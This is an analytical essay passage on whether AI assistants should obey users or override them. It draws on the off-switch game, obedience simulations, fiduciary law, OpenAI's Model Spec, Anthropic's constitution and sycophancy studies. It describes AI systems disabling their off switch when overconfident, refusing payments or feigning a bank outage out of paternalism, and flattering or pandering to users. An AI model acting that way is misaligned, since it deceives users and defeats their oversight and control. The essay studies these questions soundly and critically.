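The constitution for a "virtuous agent" in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) goes much further. Under its rules, an assistant evaluates every instruction and never treats one as a command. Helping people is commendable insofar as it lets the assistant exercise its own rational virtues, and the assistant's ultimate good is to exercise them excellently. Such an assistant might behave very well, but it would not be a trustee, because it would use its judgment for the sake of its own excellence.

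### The off-switch game

Supporters of obedience want people to be able to stop an AI system that has made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a system that uses its own judgment would let people stop it. In their model, a robot wants to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

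Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, its expected value to her is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, she gets 0. If it defers to her and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose that she errs with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

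0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is better than acting at once when 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so the human's error rate, e, must be below 0.4. The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, it does better to defer whenever the human is less likely to err than it is. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time.

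Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a continuous range of possible values and got similar results. If the human never errs, the robot never does worse by deferring. If she sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of what she wants will not defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

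In the original model, the human is also more careful when more is at stake. By its formula, someone who errs 27% of the time when an action is worth plus or minus 10 errs about 48% of the time at plus or minus 1, and only 5% at plus or minus 30. A robot that is 60% sure of the right choice would therefore consult her about the two larger decisions and make the smallest one itself. Many people would want an assistant to work this way, but people don't always choose better when the stakes are higher. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis, for example, may choose worse.

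The robot in this game defers to the person because it can learn something from her decision about what is good for her, not because she has a right to decide. As it learns more from her, that reason weakens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They are surely right about the toddler, but an overconfident robot would treat an adult the same way. The game therefore protects people least when the robot is overconfident, which is when they most need protection.

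In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Artificially adding uncertainty made it more willing to defer but eventually less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about her wishes in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

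### When people give bad orders

Three of the same researchers later studied a robot that receives orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot doesn't know what she wants, but it can learn from her orders over time and choose whether to follow each one. They measured how much better off she was with this robot than with one that always obeyed, and called the difference the autonomy advantage.

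If the person giving orders never errs, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot does better than an obedient one, but only by disobeying, since a robot that follows every order repeats all her mistakes. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from a disobedient robot, but they wait longer for that gain because their orders reveal less about what they want.

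An assistant that overrides a user's choices can leave him worse off if its model of his preferences is wrong. Suppose a man chooses 100 flights for an assistant to book, and 80 of them are the best ones for him. An assistant that knew everything he cared about might correct 15 of his 20 mistakes, so that he took the best flight 95 times. Now suppose that he avoids evening flights because he likes to put his daughter to bed, but the assistant's model includes only price and duration. It might correct the same 15 mistakes but also replace 25 of his good choices with worse ones, so that he took the best flight only 70 times, 10 fewer than if it had simply obeyed.

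Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations in which the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, it disobeyed too often and could leave her worse off than blind obedience would, which they called "rebellion regret". When the model included extra features that didn't matter to her, the robot obeyed more often than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that can consider more possible reasons for an order is less likely to mistake a sensible order for an error, so they advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

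They also devised a test for a bad model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any set of preferences within its model would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

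They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. This is sound advice, although the simulations probably make disobedience look better than it would be in practice. The simulated person has fixed preferences and makes random mistakes, while real users change their minds and make the same mistake repeatedly. The simulated robot's goals also match the person's exactly, which corresponds to π = 1 in Maskin and Tirole's model, whereas a real system may be trained to keep users as customers.

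### Loyalty in law

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers also use their own judgment on behalf of people who can't easily check it. Many of them are legally fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests before their own. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) interprets loyalty as serving a person's best interests, because her instructions to an AI system will always be incomplete. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests giving AI agents discretion under a duty of loyalty, perhaps with training that leaves them unsure of the user's goals and therefore more likely to ask.

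Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets out four fiduciary duties and applies them to AI developers:

- **Loyalty**: the developer must not put its own interests above the user's.
- **Care**: it must make informed decisions, which includes looking for harms that users can't see for themselves.
- **Good faith**: it must change the system only for purposes consistent with the relationship that users have come to rely on.
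- **Candour**: it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

The duties fall on the company because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They say existing law probably wouldn't impose a duty of loyalty on the company automatically, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and users don't control AI companies in that way. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting with regulated fields such as health care and finance, and to limit it to cases in which an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority.

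A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without causing any harm. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she partly owns does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client could not rely on her judgment. Lange applies this to the measures developers use to train models. Feedback that tracks whether users benefit creates no conflict of interest. User satisfaction is an imperfect measure, and relying on it is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the measure is misleading and keeps it because a better one would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

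A fiduciary should eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, or else prevent it from affecting her judgment. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity. Lange thinks preventing a conflict from affecting judgment is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while commercial assistants are trained partly to increase engagement. How true this is depends on private training methods and probably varies between companies.

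Loyalty is a good remedy when an AI system overrides a user's interests to benefit its developer. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its developer and doesn't mention cheaper ones with better reviews. Their rules would forbid this and require the developer to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough because users often can't see which options the agent rejected.

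A duty of loyalty, like other remedies for self-dealing, does little to restrain a sincere paternalist. Professional practice restrains her by giving clients the final say on some questions. An American lawyer may think a settlement foolish, but the client decides whether to accept it, and a competent adult can refuse an operation that her doctor recommends. Similarly, under Lange's duty of good faith, a developer that changed a system mainly because it thought the change was good for users would need a stronger justification and should offer them an alternative where possible. The fiduciary model therefore supports judgment about how to serve a person's ends more than judgment about what those ends should be.

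Lange reports that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen opposed treating digital platforms in general as fiduciaries, because the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, enforcement would be difficult at that scale, and the label might discourage stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duties to assistants that people rely on over time. Enforcement is still a problem, since users rarely discover that an agent has steered them, and each loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Lange also acknowledges that the duty of care gives developers more power over users, because developers have to watch users more closely to detect harms that users can't see.

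### The premises behind each case

The argument from authority assumes only that the person giving the order is entitled to decide the matter. This is plausible for the woman buying the boat, but not for the toddler in the car or for a man trying to find a former partner who is hiding from him. The argument from correction assumes instead that the person will notice an error and can undo it, and that the system will stop when told to. An obedient agent that can wire the woman's savings abroad in a second will stop when she tells it to, but she may not notice the error or be able to undo it.

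The case for judging depends on more conditions than the case for obeying. The system must have relevant information that the user lacks, and its model of what she wants must leave out nothing important. It must aim at her good or the public's, not its developer's. It must also be able to estimate accurately how likely it is to be wrong. Burke could claim to meet the first condition when he told Bristol that he would hear the debates, but the voters had to take the others on trust. An assistant whose model of the user's wants omits something important is especially poorly placed to judge, because it may be unable to tell a good order from a mistaken one.

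Researchers can test most of these premises, for instance by measuring how often users catch errors or how well a model predicts what people would want with more information, but such tests can't settle whether a person's authority should prevail when the system does know better. Someone who thinks that authority should prevail can accept every result in Milli and colleagues' paper and still want the assistant to make the offer on the boat.

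## Positions between obeying and judging

Someone who thinks the woman should have the final say about her boat may still want her assistant to argue with her first. Most people have similarly mixed views about representatives, and two political theorists have explained why such views don't fit on a single scale from obeying to judging.

### Wishes, interests and explanations

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin thought the quarrel between Burke and Cruger had lasted so long because each side was right about part of what representing means. A member of Parliament who regularly does the opposite of what his constituents want isn't representing them, however wise he is. But a member who only carries their orders to London isn't really acting for them either, because he is just their instrument, like MacAskill's hammer.

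In Pitkin's account, a representative uses his own judgment to act in the interest of the people he represents. Those people must be capable of judging for themselves. Someone who decides everything for people who can't judge, as a parent does for a baby, is taking care of them, not representing them. Since the representative and the people can both judge, they may disagree, but Pitkin held that this should not normally happen. When it does, the representative must explain why what the people want is not in their interest.

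Representatives should therefore follow their constituents' wishes unless they have good reasons not to. A panderer fails Pitkin's test because he has stopped pursuing his constituents' interest, and an official who overrides their wishes without giving reasons fails it too. The governor who vetoed the tax cut could pass by publishing her forecast for the hospitals. If she had vetoed it for a donor, she would have to invent an explanation, and a good auditor might detect that.

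Pitkin was writing about legislators, and her test is weaker for an AI assistant. An assistant that overrode users in one conversation out of 10,000 would rarely be at odds with them, but if it held 100 million conversations a day, it would override users 10,000 times a day. A legislature can also reverse a vote if its members' explanations convince no one, while an explanation is much less useful to someone whose savings an assistant has already spent.

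Pitkin also did not say how good the reasons must be. She thought the idea of representation sets only outer limits. Within those limits, a representative can rely more on his own judgment when a question resembles a technical problem, and should consult people more when it resembles a matter of taste. She thought most political questions fall between the two.

### Three distinctions, eight types

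Andrew Rehfeld argued in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that "trustee" and "delegate" each combine three separate things: whether the representative aims at the good of everyone or only of a part, such as his constituents; whether he relies on his own judgment or someone else's; and how far he responds to sanctions, such as the threat of losing his seat. Burke's trustee aims at the good of the nation, relies on his own judgment and gives little thought to the next election, but these features need not go together. If each can vary separately, there are eight types.

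| Aims at the good of | Relies on | Less responsive to sanctions | More responsive to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Own judgment | Burkean trustee | Madisonian lawmaker |
| Everyone | Others' judgment | Civil servant | Anti-Federalist |
| A part | Own judgment | Volunteer | Professional |
| A part | Others' judgment | Ambassador | Pared-down delegate |

An ambassador and a pared-down delegate may vote the same way for years, but the ambassador follows instructions from home because that is his job, while the delegate follows them because his voters can remove him. Cruger's honest delegate defers on principle, so he is closer to the ambassador, a role Burke said a member of Parliament should not take.

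Civil servants and ambassadors, in Rehfeld's sense, defer to other people without needing their votes. This weakens the worry that an AI system less dependent on users' approval would have more room to override them. A developer could, at least in principle, stop rewarding a model for pleasing users and still train it to do what they ask.

In each of Rehfeld's types, the representative still relies on one source of judgment for the whole job. An assistant can use its own judgment for one part of a task and the user's for another, and there are at least four ways to divide the work.

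### The man who wants a café

Suppose a man has £60,000 in savings and wants to take over a café. He shows an AI assistant his business plan and the current owner's accounts, and asks it to tell him the plan is brilliant. Then he asks it to pay the owner £30,000 for the lease and equipment. He won't be able to get that money back, and the other £30,000 is meant to cover early losses.

His plan is based on selling 150 cups of coffee a day, but the accounts show sales of about 80. Each cup brings in £2.50 after ingredients, and rent, wages and bills come to £9,000 a month. In a thirty-day month, he would make £2,250 at 150 cups a day and lose £3,000 at 80, which would use up his remaining savings in ten months. He needs to sell 120 cups a day to break even.

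A pandering assistant would praise the plan and send the money, while a paternalistic one might refuse to pay or claim that the bank's website was down.

### Frank advice, then the user's choice

An assistant can instead tell the man what it thinks and then do what he decides. It would point out the gap between 80 cups and 150, decline to call the plan brilliant, and make the payment if he still wanted it. This limits pandering because the assistant gives its own view even when he hopes to hear something else, and it limits override because he still decides what happens to his money.

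Both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have adopted versions of this position in their published guidance. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and greatly expanded it in February 2025. At the time of the expansion, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* (2025). A model was to act as a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that on 18 August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a forecast of 150 cups a day.

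OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the Spec is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, in January 2026. The table compares the two texts. The October provisions come from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the new Spec with the old one.

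| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A model should not aim at immediate approval, or adopt a slant because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. Users may openly ask for a particular perspective. | Claude should not flatter people, tell white lies or create false impressions through selective framing. It may choose a compassionate way to put the truth. |
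| Moralising | A model can raise overlooked consequences when appropriate and help the user reflect. OpenAI has removed most of its detailed guidance on style. | Anthropic counts needless caveats, and lectures that nobody asked for, among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. |
| Autonomy | A model should warn the user but not substitute its own judgment for his. | Claude should respect decisions that are the user's to make. If something legal endangers only him, it should generally favour his autonomy over his welfare. |

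An assistant that followed either text would mention the 80 cups and then, most likely, pay. The texts differ more in how they reach that result. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI widened the contrast in October by removing material on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the user's welfare against his autonomy, so a grave enough danger might outweigh his autonomy. The man can predict OpenAI's rule more easily, but Anthropic's approach gives Claude more freedom to respond if he seems to be having a breakdown.

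Both companies allow some one-sided writing. If the man asked for the best case he could put to a bank, the assistant could write it without pandering, because he would know it was a sales pitch. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to Claude's sincere statements, not to persuasive pieces a user requests. But when he asks to hear that the plan is brilliant, he probably wants a verdict he can believe, and praise would then mislead him.

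OpenAI's attempts to avoid paternalism show how easily a remedy for it can make room for pandering. In the April 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) preferred to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". A model can set a guideline aside without an explicit request if the context or the user's history suggests that he wants something else. This is sensible for swearing in a pirate story, but a model could use the same latitude to conclude from the man's excitement that he would rather not hear about the accounts. Infobae reports that under the October text, a model must not infer that a user wants a one-sided answer from what it thinks he wants to hear.

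Written guidance describes only what developers want. OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites an excessively sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of the gap. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), on the day of the October revision OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering on its free and cheapest plans but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

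Training on a written text can help. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model invent moral dilemmas from a specification partly adapted from Claude's constitution, then grade its own answers and learn from them. When a user challenged its answers, the trained model ended with the right one on 86.3% of questions, up from 84.2% before. The gain is small, and the test used questions with known answers, so it doesn't cover other kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a doubtful business plan.

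Even an assistant that followed its guidance perfectly would have to decide how hard to press its advice. If it mentions the 80 cups once, after three paragraphs of compliments, the man may miss the point. If it repeats the warning five times and makes him type out that he expects to lose his savings, it is trying to wear him down. Doctors sometimes use teach-back, asking patients to explain a risk in their own words. Once the man can say that he needs to sell 120 cups a day and the present owner sells 80, another warning would only pressure him. But it is condescending to make an adult pass such a test before he spends his own money, so the test makes more sense when he is risking £30,000 than when he is buying a pair of shoes.

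Frank advice also fails if the assistant exaggerates. Suppose it thinks the café has a 70% chance of failing but says 95% because it wants him to keep his money. He still makes the final decision, but he bases it on an estimate the assistant has distorted.

### Dividing by subject

Another approach is to let the assistant's judgment prevail on some questions and the user's on others. One way to divide the questions is to separate facts from values. The assistant would not change its estimate of the café's sales because the man objected, but it would let him decide whether a year of running his own café is worth £60,000. The other way is to separate risks to the user from harm to other people. The assistant would defer to the man about risking his own savings, but not about risking someone else's.

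A rough calculation shows why dividing facts from values can help. Suppose the right decision depends on correctly judging both the café's likely sales and how much the man values owning it. He is right about sales 60% of the time and about what he values 90% of the time, while the assistant is right 85% and 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, he would reach the right decision alone in 54% of cases (0.6 × 0.9), and the assistant alone in 51% (0.85 × 0.6). If each judged what they know best, they would reach it in 76.5% (0.85 × 0.9). Like Maskin and Tirole's hybrid, the combination can beat both extremes. Even if the man and the assistant swapped questions half the time, they would be right in about 56% of cases, slightly more often than either alone.

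Honest mistakes about whether a question is one of fact or preference therefore do limited damage in this example. Misclassification is more dangerous when the assistant has a motive for it. A pandering assistant could treat the sales forecast as a matter of how ambitious the man feels, and so defer to him on a question of fact. A paternalistic one could present its view that he would be happier in his present job as a finding about the café. Either assistant could claim to have respected the boundary between fact and preference.

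The developer may also have a self-interested motive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This is a legitimate business aim, but it gives a developer some reason to classify an embarrassing payment as dangerous. If the assistant refused to pay mainly to spare its developer bad headlines, the refusal would be self-serving override.

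The boundary between risks to himself and harm to others is no easier to apply. Suppose half the savings belong to the man's wife, who knows nothing about the café. An assistant that won't pay until she agrees is protecting her, so its refusal isn't paternalism. But the bank may let either of them spend from a joint account, and he may say they have always managed money this way. Even if all the money were his, losing it could affect his children and creditors. If any effect on other people justified overriding him, the assistant could block almost any large decision he made.

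The husband can't be the only judge of what is his own business, because he could claim that everything is. The assistant shouldn't decide case by case either, because it could then expand its own authority. A developer can publish the categories in advance so that he at least knows what to expect, but no list will cover every situation in a marriage. Zhang and colleagues have a promising way to train for such cases, using pairs of scenarios that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the assistant has proper authorisation. A model could learn from a similar pair that the payment is acceptable only if the wife has agreed, but someone would still have to decide that her agreement is the decisive fact.

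### Asking before departing

An assistant can also follow instructions by default and, when it sees a reason not to, ask the user before doing anything different. It gives Pitkin's explanation while the user can still reply. In the café case, it would remind the man that he can't recover the £30,000, mention the 80 cups, and ask whether he wants to pay now, pay later or negotiate.

Asking the user first limits override because the assistant needs his agreement before it departs from his instructions. Alone, it does not limit pandering, since a panderer never departs from instructions. To limit pandering, the assistant must also question some instructions it is ready to carry out. OpenAI's October text covers both situations. According to Mowshowitz, a model should check when it expects that a user might not endorse his request on reflection, and when it sees an opportunity he might want to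 take. OpenAI's examples include an angry e-mail that the user may regret sending.

In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. He hasn't mentioned his severe peanut allergy, but the model can see it in an old order confirmation. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It considers it an error to place the order without mentioning the allergy, or to add the note without asking, because the note would share medical information without his consent. Mowshowitz accepts the principle but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

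Sometimes an assistant can state its assumptions instead of stopping to ask. Infobae describes a user who wants help comparing job offers, where the model's memory includes his earlier remark that he wanted predictable hours. The model may rank the offers accordingly if it states the assumption and lets him correct it. This works for a comparison because he can revise it, but it wouldn't work for a payment he can't reverse.

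How often the assistant should ask depends on what is at stake. Suppose a question has a 5% chance of changing the man's mind about a £30,000 purchase. If the purchase is a mistake, asking saves him £1,500 on average and takes a minute. With the same chance of changing his mind, asking about a mistaken £20 order for napkins saves him £1 on average. If the assistant asks about every order, he will soon approve them all without reading, including the £30,000 one. Anthropic likewise tells Claude that pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

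Under the October rules, a model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. An assistant therefore shouldn't ignore the effects of a large payment just because it thinks the café is probably imaginary. But OpenAI also moved its general principle on controlling and communicating side effects to the level that users can override. The man could tell the assistant to stop reporting side effects, which respects his authority but removes some protection when he is most excited.

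Asking the man also fails when he can't answer. Suppose the owner wants the money by five o'clock and the man is on a plane. If the assistant needs his agreement before it departs from an instruction, it should pay, because he told it to. Many people would prefer it to wait before doing something irreversible, but he may lose the café if it waits.

An assistant can ask only about problems it has noticed. If it has learned in training that users dislike having their figures checked, it may never compare a forecast with the accounts. It then has no doubts to hide, like the official in Maskin and Tirole's model who skips the research, so a rule requiring it to raise doubts will not help the user.

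### Permission in advance

The man could also authorise the assistant in advance to override him. Suppose he knows he gets carried away, so in January he tells the assistant never to move more than £10,000 of his savings without waiting a week, even if he insists. In April he finds the café and tells the assistant to pay the owner immediately.

People sometimes call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An assistant that waits is still being paternalistic, but at the man's own request, only about large payments, and only for a week. The arrangement also weakens the incentive to pander, because he has told the assistant that he expects it to disappoint him. He could do the same for advice by telling it in January to begin with the worst flaw in any plan he later shows it, whatever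 he asks for then.

OpenAI gives such instructions only limited force. Under its rules, as Mowshowitz explains, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source. If a user tells the model not to let him order sweets and then orders a lava cake, the model reminds him of his earlier instruction. If he says he still wants the cake, the model orders it. In the café case, the man could avoid the week's wait by writing one more sentence. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make it considerably harder to change their minds. Anthropic favours caution in general terms, telling Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

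A firm lock is useful only if the person judged better when he set it than he does later. Ulysses did, because he knew what the song would do to him and learned nothing from it that should have changed the ship's course. The man, however, might learn something that should change his decision. Suppose that since January he has agreed to supply a nearby office with 60 cups a day. Added to the present 80, that would bring his sales to 140 cups a day and make him £1,500 a month, so the café would now be a reasonable purchase. The assistant would have to work out whether he had new information or was only excited, though he had set the lock to spare it that kind of judgment.

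Some existing schemes avoid that judgment by fixing the duration in advance. Britain's GAMSTOP lets gamblers exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for a set period that they can't end early. This suits gambling because people rarely regret missing a bet. For savings, the man might instead name his sister as the person who can release him, provided she is willing and has no stake in the money.

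A developer could also abuse advance permission. If the man ticked a box at sign-up letting the assistant protect him from poor financial decisions, he would have agreed to almost anything, including an assistant that blocked the café and steered his savings into the developer's own investment fund. A permission worth relying on would cover only specified decisions, end on a set date, and not be a condition of using the product.

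He also needs a way to cancel the rule. He could be free to cancel it at any time, with the change taking effect a week later. That would keep him from abandoning the rule on impulse without binding him to it for years. But the café's owner may not wait a week, and if the office contract is real, the man will have missed out on a good business because of a rule he no longer believes in.

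## Whether AI systems pander, and why

The man with the café needs protection from flattery only if assistants tend to flatter him. Researchers have found this tendency in almost every model they have tested, though to very different degrees. They disagree about how much of the flattery is pandering, whether training on human approval causes it, and whether users can protect themselves by noticing it.

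### Five invented voters

*AI Pandering* is the most direct test of whether chatbots pander to people's politics. In January and February 2026, James Bisbee, Joshua Clinton, Jennifer Larson and Diana Da In Lee of Vanderbilt University audited xAI's Grok and the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. They had a third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five political characters instead of recruiting voters. The characters ranged from a right-wing populist to a progressive activist, and each had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. All 15 versions argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines, and the researchers ran each version 100 times. The characters defended their opinions without stating their politics.

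The researchers then measured how far the chatbot came to agree with the character, which news sources it recommended, and how confident it sounded about certain facts.

In the most striking result from *AI Pandering*, the chatbots converged on the character's original view in 60 to 90% of conversations. But this is weak evidence of pandering, because the chatbots might have expressed many of those views anyway. The mainstream liberal argued that American elections are secure and that medical professionals should judge vaccine safety, and a chatbot would probably tell anyone the same. Some of the conservative positions were also easy to accept, such as the claim that people have a right to question official medical advice.

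The character also decided when it had won. DeepSeek had instructions to end a conversation with one codeword if it had persuaded the chatbot and another if it concluded that it never would. The researchers write that confrontational characters drew the strongest pandering. Yet in their detailed results, four of the five characters won agreement least often when they were confrontational, at rates between 50% and 89%. An angry character that never gives ground may simply be slow to declare victory. (In a separate check, GPT-4o read the transcripts and found that the characters rarely abandoned their own positions, so the agreement did not come from DeepSeek giving in.)

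The researchers also scored how similar the two sides' statements were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the character and its tone. The score rose by only 0.0016 with each further exchange, or about 0.016 over ten, so most of the similarity was there from the first reply. That fits the researchers' claim that pandering emerges rapidly, but a chatbot that simply answers the point put to it could produce the same pattern. They also found slight persistence from one topic to the next, with the score rising by about 0.0055 for each later topic, or 0.011 by the third.

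The best evidence comes from questions that the researchers asked the chatbots in identical words after each set of conversations. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" more than 85% of the time for centrist and liberal characters, but only 60 to 70% of the time for the right-wing populist. Since the question was the same, the difference must come from the earlier conversation. The centrist is a reasonable stand-in for a neutral user, so this result comes close to meeting the test of a changed answer.

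ChatGPT seldom told the populist anything false, however. When it hedged, it typically acknowledged "concerns" first and then said that investigations had found no evidence. Its written answers on vaccines and the climate hardly changed, and it told almost every character that vaccines do not do more harm than good. The researchers suggest that chatbots hedge where they can do so without plain misinformation. This is a much milder failure than Earl Warren's signing of a law he seems to have thought wrong, but a voter who hopes to hear that the election was stolen can take a hedge as support.

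The recommendations differed far more. Of Grok's suggestions of news outlets that the ratings site AllSides places on the right, 95% went to the two conservative characters, and 81% of its suggestions of outlets on the left went to the two liberals. ChatGPT gave 39% of its health-food and vegan restaurant suggestions to the progressive activist, where an even split would have been 20%, and 66% of its recommendations of George Orwell to the right-wing populist. Tailoring a recommendation to the user can be good service, as when a librarian gives a socialist a socialist book. It is pandering only if the user wanted a reliable source and the chatbot had evidence that a different one was better, and the audit cannot show that these conditions were met.

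Bisbee and his colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, because DeepSeek's characters were clearer and more consistent than most people. To see whether anything similar happens outside the laboratory, they examined 7,674 political conversations between real users and older versions of ChatGPT. They counted partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and the chatbot's language from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 higher on average. When they compared conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42. People also pick up each other's words out of politeness, so this shows accommodation more than pandering.

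Real users may also be hard to pander to because models often can't tell what their politics are. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked to a chatbot for two weeks, and models then guessed each person's politics from the conversations. The participants said the guesses were right about half the time, according to TUN's *Personalized AI Chatbots Risk Becoming Yes-Men*. Mirroring of users' political views increased only when the conversations had revealed something about those views.

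### The same question, a different answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already run cleaner tests on questions with known answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and credited it to the wrong poet, such as Sylvia Plath instead of John Donne. The assistants often repeated the mistake without comment. Ignorance can't have been the reason, because the researchers used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked.

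Their other tests gave similar results. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, for Meta's Llama 2. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the first. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, although assistants don't always change their answer after apologising. Assistants also praised the same argument more if the user said he liked it, and criticised it more if he said he didn't.

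All five assistants are now obsolete. The most recent broad measurement comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to draw agreement, and labelled in advance whether each claim deserved it, so models were not penalized for agreeing with a user who was right. They tested 14 models, the newest being Claude 4.6 Opus, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst.

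That spread alone shows only that some models agree too much. To find out whether the user's identity affected the answers, the researchers added a one-paragraph description of the user before the same message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. This result meets the changed-answer test, except where a description happened to contain real evidence for the user's claim.

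The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a message signalled little openness to disagreement. Without any description of the user, they did so for 34% of these messages and 14% of those that signalled a lot of openness. Adding the description raised agreement by the same amount, on average, whether the stakes were medium or high, whereas Maskin and Tirole's official panders less when a decision matters more to her.

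Past conversations had smaller effects. A long conversation that revealed a personality raised inappropriate agreement by roughly 2 points, even when the personality was a different user's. A long technical conversation lowered it by about 1.5 points. That drop conflicts a little with the two-week study, in which a long conversation on any subject could make some models more agreeable. Bhattacharjee's experiment was better controlled because it used invented users and fixed messages, but the two-week study's 38 participants were real people with their own reasons for talking to a chatbot.

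None of the 14 models came out in the second half of 2026, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's October change to GPT-6 made it less likely to give way, or whether newer models in general are better. Such measurements tend to come out months after the models do. The Vanderbilt audit, for example, tested GPT-4o in 2026.

### What raters reward

These tests don't show why the models behave this way. To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people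 chose. But no feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed the same dataset and two others. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website vote between answers. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to capture a wide range of values. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

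| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
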